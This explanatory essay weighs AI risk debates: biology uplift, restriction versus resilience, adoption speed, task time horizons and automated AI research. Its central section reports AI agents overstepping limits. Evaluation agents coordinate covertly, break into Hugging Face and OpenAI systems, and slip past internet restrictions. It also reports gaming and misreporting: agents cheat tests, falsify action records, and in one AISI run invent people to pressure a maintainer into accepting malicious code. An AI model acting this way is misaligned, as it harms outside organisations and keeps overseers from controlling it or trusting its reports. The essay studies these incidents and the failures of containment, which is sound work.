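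In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks either with help from AI models or with the internet alone. Measuring AI's added harm requires this comparison. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

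The researchers also pooled the results for individual tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even slightly reduced the chance of success. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three tasks in a row, a novice would be about 2.7 times as likely to finish all three. In the trial, novices with AI finished all three less often than those without it, but there were only nine successes overall, too few to show whether AI helped.

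The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked and might need help with different problems. Newer models may be much better. In AISI's hardest hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so one generation can make a large difference, at least in hacking.

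Anthropic gave a more worrying assessment in June 2026, in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. This finding and the trial's could both be right, because a well-funded group with trained staff is very different from a novice. However, Anthropic was judging its own model, while the trial measured what people did. No published trial has tested whether 2026 models help people in a laboratory.

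Kapoor and Narayanan argue that getting information is only one obstacle to a mass attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical knowledge that is hard to learn from text. Governments can strengthen these obstacles by requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their orders, and by tracking dangerous substances. These measures would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

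Defending against a biological attack is nevertheless harder than defending against a cyberattack. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and distribute while the disease spreads. This makes prevention far more important than it is for most cyberattacks.

### Restriction or resilience

Dangers like these led Thompson to argue in May 2026 that AI needs more than ordinary regulation. He thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan quote him as saying that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He didn't say exactly what those regulations should be.

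Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on a harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and avoids the normal democratic process. They are open to some such measures but want stronger reasons for the more extreme ones. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is that restrictions on AI won't last, because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons only because that uranium is hard to obtain, and even then they needed inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Advanced chips come closest to such a bottleneck, and the US restricts their export, but an attacker can download a finished model instead of training one. Kapoor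 and Narayanan conclude that restriction can delay the spread of AI by only months unless governments also control open-weight models and license developers, and they fear that such powers would keep growing.

They would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand a harm and recover from it. This would include helping hospitals and small businesses search their systems for flaws, paying people who report flaws, and screening orders for biological materials. These measures would protect people no matter which company or country built the model, but restriction depends on a single barrier, which could fail if a breakthrough made models much cheaper to train.

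The weakness of this plan is that governments may not carry it out. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on resilience has been underwhelming, partly because so many agencies and legislators have to cooperate. A president can restrict a few companies much more quickly than Congress can pay for new computers in thousands of hospitals. If governments are too disorganised to build resilience, that is a reason to value whatever delay restriction can provide.

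The two sides would disagree less if AI agents never acted on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available so that defenders can use it, but they acknowledge that this could make an uncontrollable superintelligence more likely, if one is possible. People who hold the third view therefore have a reason to support restricting access to powerful AI even if that does little to stop criminals.

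### How many months restriction buys

Kapoor and Narayanan assert that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the lag for open-weight models at about a year in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024). *Open-Weight Models Lag State-of-the-Art by Around 3 Months on Average* (2025) put it at an average of about three months on a general index of ability.

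OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level in September 2026. An open-weight model of similar ability would appear in about December 2026 on the shorter estimate, or about September 2027 on the longer one. Neither estimate is specific to hacking, where the lag could be shorter or longer. Once a developer publishes a dangerous model, nobody can recall every copy, and users can remove its safeguards.

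The tool in the FBI's warning shows how hard a recall would be. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet. Restricting only the most capable AI models would not have stopped its users either. They mostly chose Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek, which gave good enough results without visible safeguards.

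Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous model creates a 1% chance of a disastrous attack each year until defences are complete in ten years. The total risk is about 9.6%. If governments delay the model by six months while defences improve on the same schedule, the risk falls to about 9.1%. If greater resilience instead halves the yearly chance, it falls to about 4.9%. Governments would have to delay the model by five years to reduce the risk as much.

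So Kapoor and Narayanan are right to give resilience priority if a delay lasts only months. But half a percentage point would matter a great deal if the disaster could kill millions of people. Defenders could use the extra months to repair the most important systems. The figures also depend on resilience working equally well against every kind of attack, which is doubtful for biological ones.

### Worms, encryption and bombs

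Kapoor and Narayanan support their case with examples of earlier dangers. In the internet's early years, worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, did billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded by improving their products, testing them automatically, distributing fixes faster and paying people to report flaws, while governments did not restrict access to computers.

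This precedent fits most cyberattacks well, because victims can usually restore their systems and learn from the experience. But the precedent depended on society surviving its mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a while, and the same period of adjustment could be disastrous if the attack were a contagious disease.

Continued restrictions on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, would have done harm. In the 1990s, the US government limited exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their communications, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. This history is a strong argument for giving defenders access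 to AI that finds software flaws, but a weaker one for similar access in biology, because encryption mainly protects people and its worst misuse could not start a pandemic.

The third example is bomb-making instructions. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute such instructions on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The information remained available, but bombings did not become commonplace. This supports the argument that materials, skill and intent matter as much as information.

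A bomb kills only people near it. If easier access to instructions doubled the number of bombings from a low base, the result would be terrible but limited, and the police could respond. A contagious disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it, so a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe. Even if it is safe to leave bomb-making instructions online, it may not be safe to leave similar instructions for spreading a disease.

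Kapoor and Narayanan also mention dynamite, which terrorists used so widely that governments expanded police surveillance. Societies also accepted extraordinary government powers in response to nuclear weapons. The case for such powers is strongest where a single attack could do irreparable damage and where restrictions would work.

For biology, the most promising restriction may be on genetic material rather than on AI. Kapoor and Narayanan count screening orders for this material as resilience, but screening works by stopping dangerous people from getting something they need, as controls on uranium do. An attacker can copy an AI model at almost no cost, but still has to get the physical materials from somewhere.

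## Do AI systems act against instructions?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that nobody had told them to attack. The criminals in the FBI's warning, by contrast, chose their own victims and used AI to reach them. Older internet harms also followed human instructions. A computer worm, for example, spreads because its author wrote it to spread. How much this difference matters depends on why the agents attacked and how easily people could have stopped them.

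### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some run for days. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

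Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, came across traces of other agents and set up an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for the research group Redwood Research.

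About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, but agents that found the message board usually took part. Of the 533 already active there when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and groups developed ways to veto each other's plans and to prove who had written a message.

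Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. Hugging Face hosts datasets for AI research, so they searched it for clues about the scoring.

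Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to understand the scoring program, not to steal answers. OpenAI's report emphasizes stealing answers more. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts.

The agents attacked another company to defeat a check that they mistakenly believed was part of the test. OpenAI's version of the test did not examine how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

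Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. No agent tried to alert a person, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

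Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of this. They were nearly always trying to fool the scoring program, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

Supporters of the third view expect agents to gain resources and resist being stopped. The agents did seek resources, and 66 of the sample of 100 showed interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login details. But some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts because the results might help the others, though some of these agents already believed they could no longer pass and so had little to lose. Their behaviour is better explained by a shared aim of beating the test than by a drive to survive.

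These findings have a serious weakness. The three investigators had six days to examine more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

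### How people found and stopped them

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May, agents started leaving messages for each other during training, and an OpenAI team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call traced the cause but advised that the run could continue.

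A week later, the agents' activity crashed a shared service. After finding that agents had taken administrator control of the service, OpenAI rebuilt it and fixed the flaw they had used. The company restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for such incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

Nobody at OpenAI intervened during the attack. All eleven main coordinators had stopped running by early 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

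Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and then disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and set off another alarm. The next day, staff found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face and stopped the tests. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

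Eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alarm that led OpenAI to its own agents. The incident was still far from a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since OpenAI could shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing. The coordinators also stopped when they did partly by luck.

### Other companies and the British tests

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had this problem. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

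The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the companies were using these incidents to advertise how powerful their models were. That is unlikely to explain the Hugging Face case, because the victim disclosed it before anyone knew which company's model was involved. It is also unlikely to explain a later incident at Britain's AISI, a government body that sells no models.

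AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking tests with seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert.

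| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

AISI's tests differed from ordinary use, so the 8% is not the chance that an agent will misbehave there. AISI asked the agents to hack, gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, whereas most people use agents for other work with the filters on. AISI did not tell the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond its task.

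The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to break the rules would be.

Even if AI agents rarely overstep their limits in ordinary use, they could still cause many incidents. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent oversteps its limits in 1 in 100 difficult tasks under test conditions and 1 in 10,000 in a commercial product. If customers set a million such tasks a day, there would be 100 incidents daily.

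### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

AISI later tested for unrequested attacks inside a full simulation, where agents could not harm a real organisation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its filters against hacking switched off, completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures include only completed attacks, so Astra may have been more skilled at them without being more inclined to try.

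OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before its planned public release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is a newspaper's account of a company's private tests, so it is weaker evidence than the investigations by AISI and METR. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but the Zero Energy results measured how well that model could hack, not whether it stayed within its instructions.

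The decision fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that poorly controlled AI is bad business, because OpenAI dropped or delayed a product that customers would have paid for. But it also suggests that OpenAI had not solved the problem two months after the break-in.

### Badly contained tests

These incidents can be read as security failures with ordinary remedies. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, switched off safeguards, ignored alarms and relied on a barrier that the agents could get through. AISI allowed its agents onto the open internet without software to monitor them as they worked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this view of the AISI case, writing on his blog that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

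The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigation suggests they wanted power for its own sake. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

The proposed remedies are also familiar. OpenAI has tightened its network restrictions, put stronger barriers around risky programs and expanded the automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, which is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after it knew what to look for.

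Stronger barriers did not immediately end the problem. On 20 September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped the affected training run, so its detection worked better than it had in July, but its containment failed again.

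### A warning about more capable agents

The other reading is that poor containment only revealed a problem already in the models. OpenAI itself calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The agents had clear instructions about which method would count, recognised that the attack was out of scope and carried on.

Their training had encouraged this. OpenAI rewards models for completing tasks, and some had earned rewards by cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. Its training rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs that led to the research model. Agents also shared forbidden information with each other much more often as one of those runs went on.

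This supports the premise that developers cannot yet reliably set a system's aims. OpenAI wanted a model that was persistent and worked well with others, but the model also showed these traits when it cheated. More capable agents could behave the same way on systems that matter more than a dataset website, and could be better at avoiding detection.

In some of AISI's runs, agents went beyond their task even though they had what they needed to complete it as intended, so impossible tasks do not explain all of this behaviour. But AISI could not establish when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people rather than characters in a test. Deceiving someone the agent believes to be fictional is still a safety problem, but it is weaker evidence that the agent is willing to harm people.

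The two readings imply many of the same next steps for developers. They differ on whether better security will be enough as agents improve, and some observations would help settle that.

| What to observe | Result favouring ordinary security | Result favouring a deeper problem | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with solvable tasks and explicit limits | They stay within the limits | Some still break them | Some AISI agents with solvable tasks went too far, but nobody had given them explicit limits |
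| Models trained without rewards for cheating | They stop cheating | They cheat where monitors cannot see | Unclear, though GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly left its authorised scope |
| More capable models under the same controls | Incidents become no more common | Incidents become more common | GPT-6 Astra completed more simulated attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because of greater skill |
| Whom agents deceive | Only automated scoring programs | People who could stop them | Mostly scoring programs at OpenAI, but a real software maintainer in AISI's worst case |
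| Agents in ordinary use | Serious cases remain absent or very rare | Similar cases appear despite normal safeguards | AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests |

The evidence in the table weakly suggests that the models have a deeper problem. It comes from a few developers' models under unusual conditions, and better security has clearly reduced some of the danger.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI covered neither question. They could not run new experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

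## Is there time to adapt?

OpenAI strengthened its controls within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face. People on different sides of the AI debate mostly accept that companies and governments learn from such failures, but they disagree about how much time there is to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects of AI to take decades, because organisations change slowly. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself long before most organisations have changed.

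### The boldest users set the pace

As evidence of slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, review about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of this software still uses simple, decades-old statistical methods.

The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most cautious users, and that the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a tool for predicting sepsis has to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Companies can be bold too. After X updated its chatbot Grok in July 2025, Grok began calling itself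 "MechaHitler". X took Grok down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

Surveys like these count everyone who has used a chatbot, which can include a doctor who asks one to check her treatment plan but still makes the decision herself. They do show that individuals can bypass their institutions and any safeguards there. They are weaker evidence of rapid economic change, because that may require whole organisations to work differently, as factories had to after electrification.

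The AI Futures Project's other, more serious objection is that the most important early adopters are governments, armed forces and the AI developers themselves. Developers face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can start using a new one immediately. If AI speeds up AI research, a dangerous system could exist inside one company while hospitals are still deciding whether to buy an earlier product. OpenAI's agents had no customers when they attacked Hugging Face, so AI can already do harm without being widely adopted.

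### Trying AI and relying on it

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users less than four years after its launch. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, and it counted monthly users, which is an easier standard. OpenAI says ChatGPT then grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days in 2026.

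ChatGPT also had far more potential users. About 20% of the roughly 6 billion people online today use it each week. Four years after Facebook opened, it had fewer than 100 million users out of roughly 1.5 billion people online, or less than 7%. ChatGPT is still well ahead as a share of people online, though Facebook admitted only students for much of that time.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of its arrival as a mass-market product. The internet had reached about 20% at the same stage.

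But most of those adults used AI infrequently. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. That is a fair point about a few powerful users, but it doesn't show that the economy as a whole depends on AI.

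The study dates from August 2024, and use has deepened since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks the longer they have it. More than 100 million customers now pay for it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). That is only about 8% of weekly users.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, more than half of firms would use AI in just under five years. New technologies rarely spread at a steady rate, and a firm can answer yes because one employee drafts emails with a chatbot. Still, these figures suggest that governments have years, though probably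 not decades, to prepare for harms that depend on most firms changing how they work.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI's growing ability comes from METR, the group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave AI models the same tasks. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

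Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks that take a programmer 15 minutes, 50% of those that take five hours and 10% of those that take two days. Its time horizon is five hours, even if the model finishes in ten minutes. The time horizon doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A business that needs a tool to work nearly every time would care more about the 15-minute tasks.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that time horizons for software tasks had doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had one of about 12 hours.

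More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. A five-hour horizon would grow to about 16 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, and to 40 hours if it doubled every four.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The plausible range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them. For many of the longest tasks, METR had also estimated how long a person would need instead of timing people doing them.

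These problems affect the trend less than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be distorted if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which the check could not rule out.

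A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that ability grows steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. The early growth from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

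METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

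### Real work at AI companies

The writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons exaggerate what AI can do, because the tests use tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that agents can handle only much shorter tasks than the METR trend implies, and that the gap is widening.

OpenAI's figures support him on the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

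| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

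Naam is right that the charts overstate current ability, but the same table from OpenAI shows rapid progress. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could manage at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months.

### AI that does AI research

If AI helps build better AI, each improvement could make the next one arrive sooner. Anthropic tracks how much of its research and development its model Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. In September, it said it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

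METR reached a more dramatic conclusion in November, after its staff had spent 11 weeks at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The two findings may differ partly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, so the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

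METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The company's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the newest internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report. Even accurate answers could be compatible with a doubling, because if AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

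METR's estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which are the ones AI does best. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. That could mean Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested.

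Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. That may be true, but it is also a convenient reason for a company with competitors to give. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that evaluators such as METR still get access to these companies only with their consent.

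The public also sees progress late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. Scores for unreleased models make that argument harder to believe. A government that waits for models to be released will therefore start its response several months behind the developers.

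### Whether the loop would keep going

The pace of AI progress can double without doubling again, because better AI speeds up research but the remaining problems may be harder. In each of three invented cases, the first improvement takes 12 months and every improvement then doubles the speed of research.

- If each improvement needs the same amount of work as the last, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of them would fit into two years.
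- If each needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, they take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. Progress still speeds up, but less sharply.
- If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18, 27 and about 40 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closest to reality. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, whether in computing power, data or research ideas. It was not confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

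Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate research gradually, with no single moment when it takes over the job. The AI Futures Project also expects gradual automation but thinks it will be extremely fast. The evidence so far fits both views, since people at Anthropic and OpenAI still direct the research and AI mostly assists them.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but it found a reason for concern about how companies would recognise the danger. It thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Such a threshold gives people little time to adapt if they can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

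### How long laws took

UN investigators criticised Facebook's role in Myanmar in 2018. In December 2020, the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. The EU adopted the law in 2022 and began applying it to those platforms in August 2023, five years after the UN report. The Commission did not impose its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, until December 2025.

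Protection for children took longer. The psychologist Jean Twenge warned in a widely read 2017 magazine article that smartphones were harming teenagers. Australia passed its law against social media accounts for under-16s in November 2024, and it took effect in December 2025. Even after that delay, Australia acted before researchers had agreed on how much harm social media does.

Governments have responded sooner to AI, at least when measured from the launch of the main product.

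| Response | Start | Years since launch | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, in full | February 2024 | 20 (Facebook) | Yes |
| Australia's under-16 rule | December 2025 | 15 (Instagram) | Yes |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 2.7 (ChatGPT) | Yes |
| California's law on advanced AI | January 2026 | 3.1 (ChatGPT) | Yes |
| OpenAI's first training pause | August 2026 | 3.7 (ChatGPT) | No |
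| White House accord | September 2026 | 3.8 (ChatGPT) | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 4.1 (ChatGPT) | Yes |

The comparison is a little too favorable to the AI laws. The Commission had proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, mainly with other kinds of AI in mind, so legislators could add general-purpose models to an existing draft. They had also just seen what happened when governments left social media alone.

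The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would grow 16-fold during the 16-month delay to December 2027. On the slower trend of doubling every seven months, it would grow about fivefold.

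The American laws require less. California makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These disclosures give officials and researchers information they lacked in Facebook's early years, but the law does not force a developer to stop training a dangerous model.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

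### Companies that stopped for a while

The companies reacted fastest. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When one of OpenAI's agents got past its internet restrictions in September, the company announced a broader pause in work that let its most capable models use tools.

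These pauses cost money, and social media companies did nothing comparable in their first decade. The pauses are good evidence that a frightening incident can change a company's behaviour within weeks.

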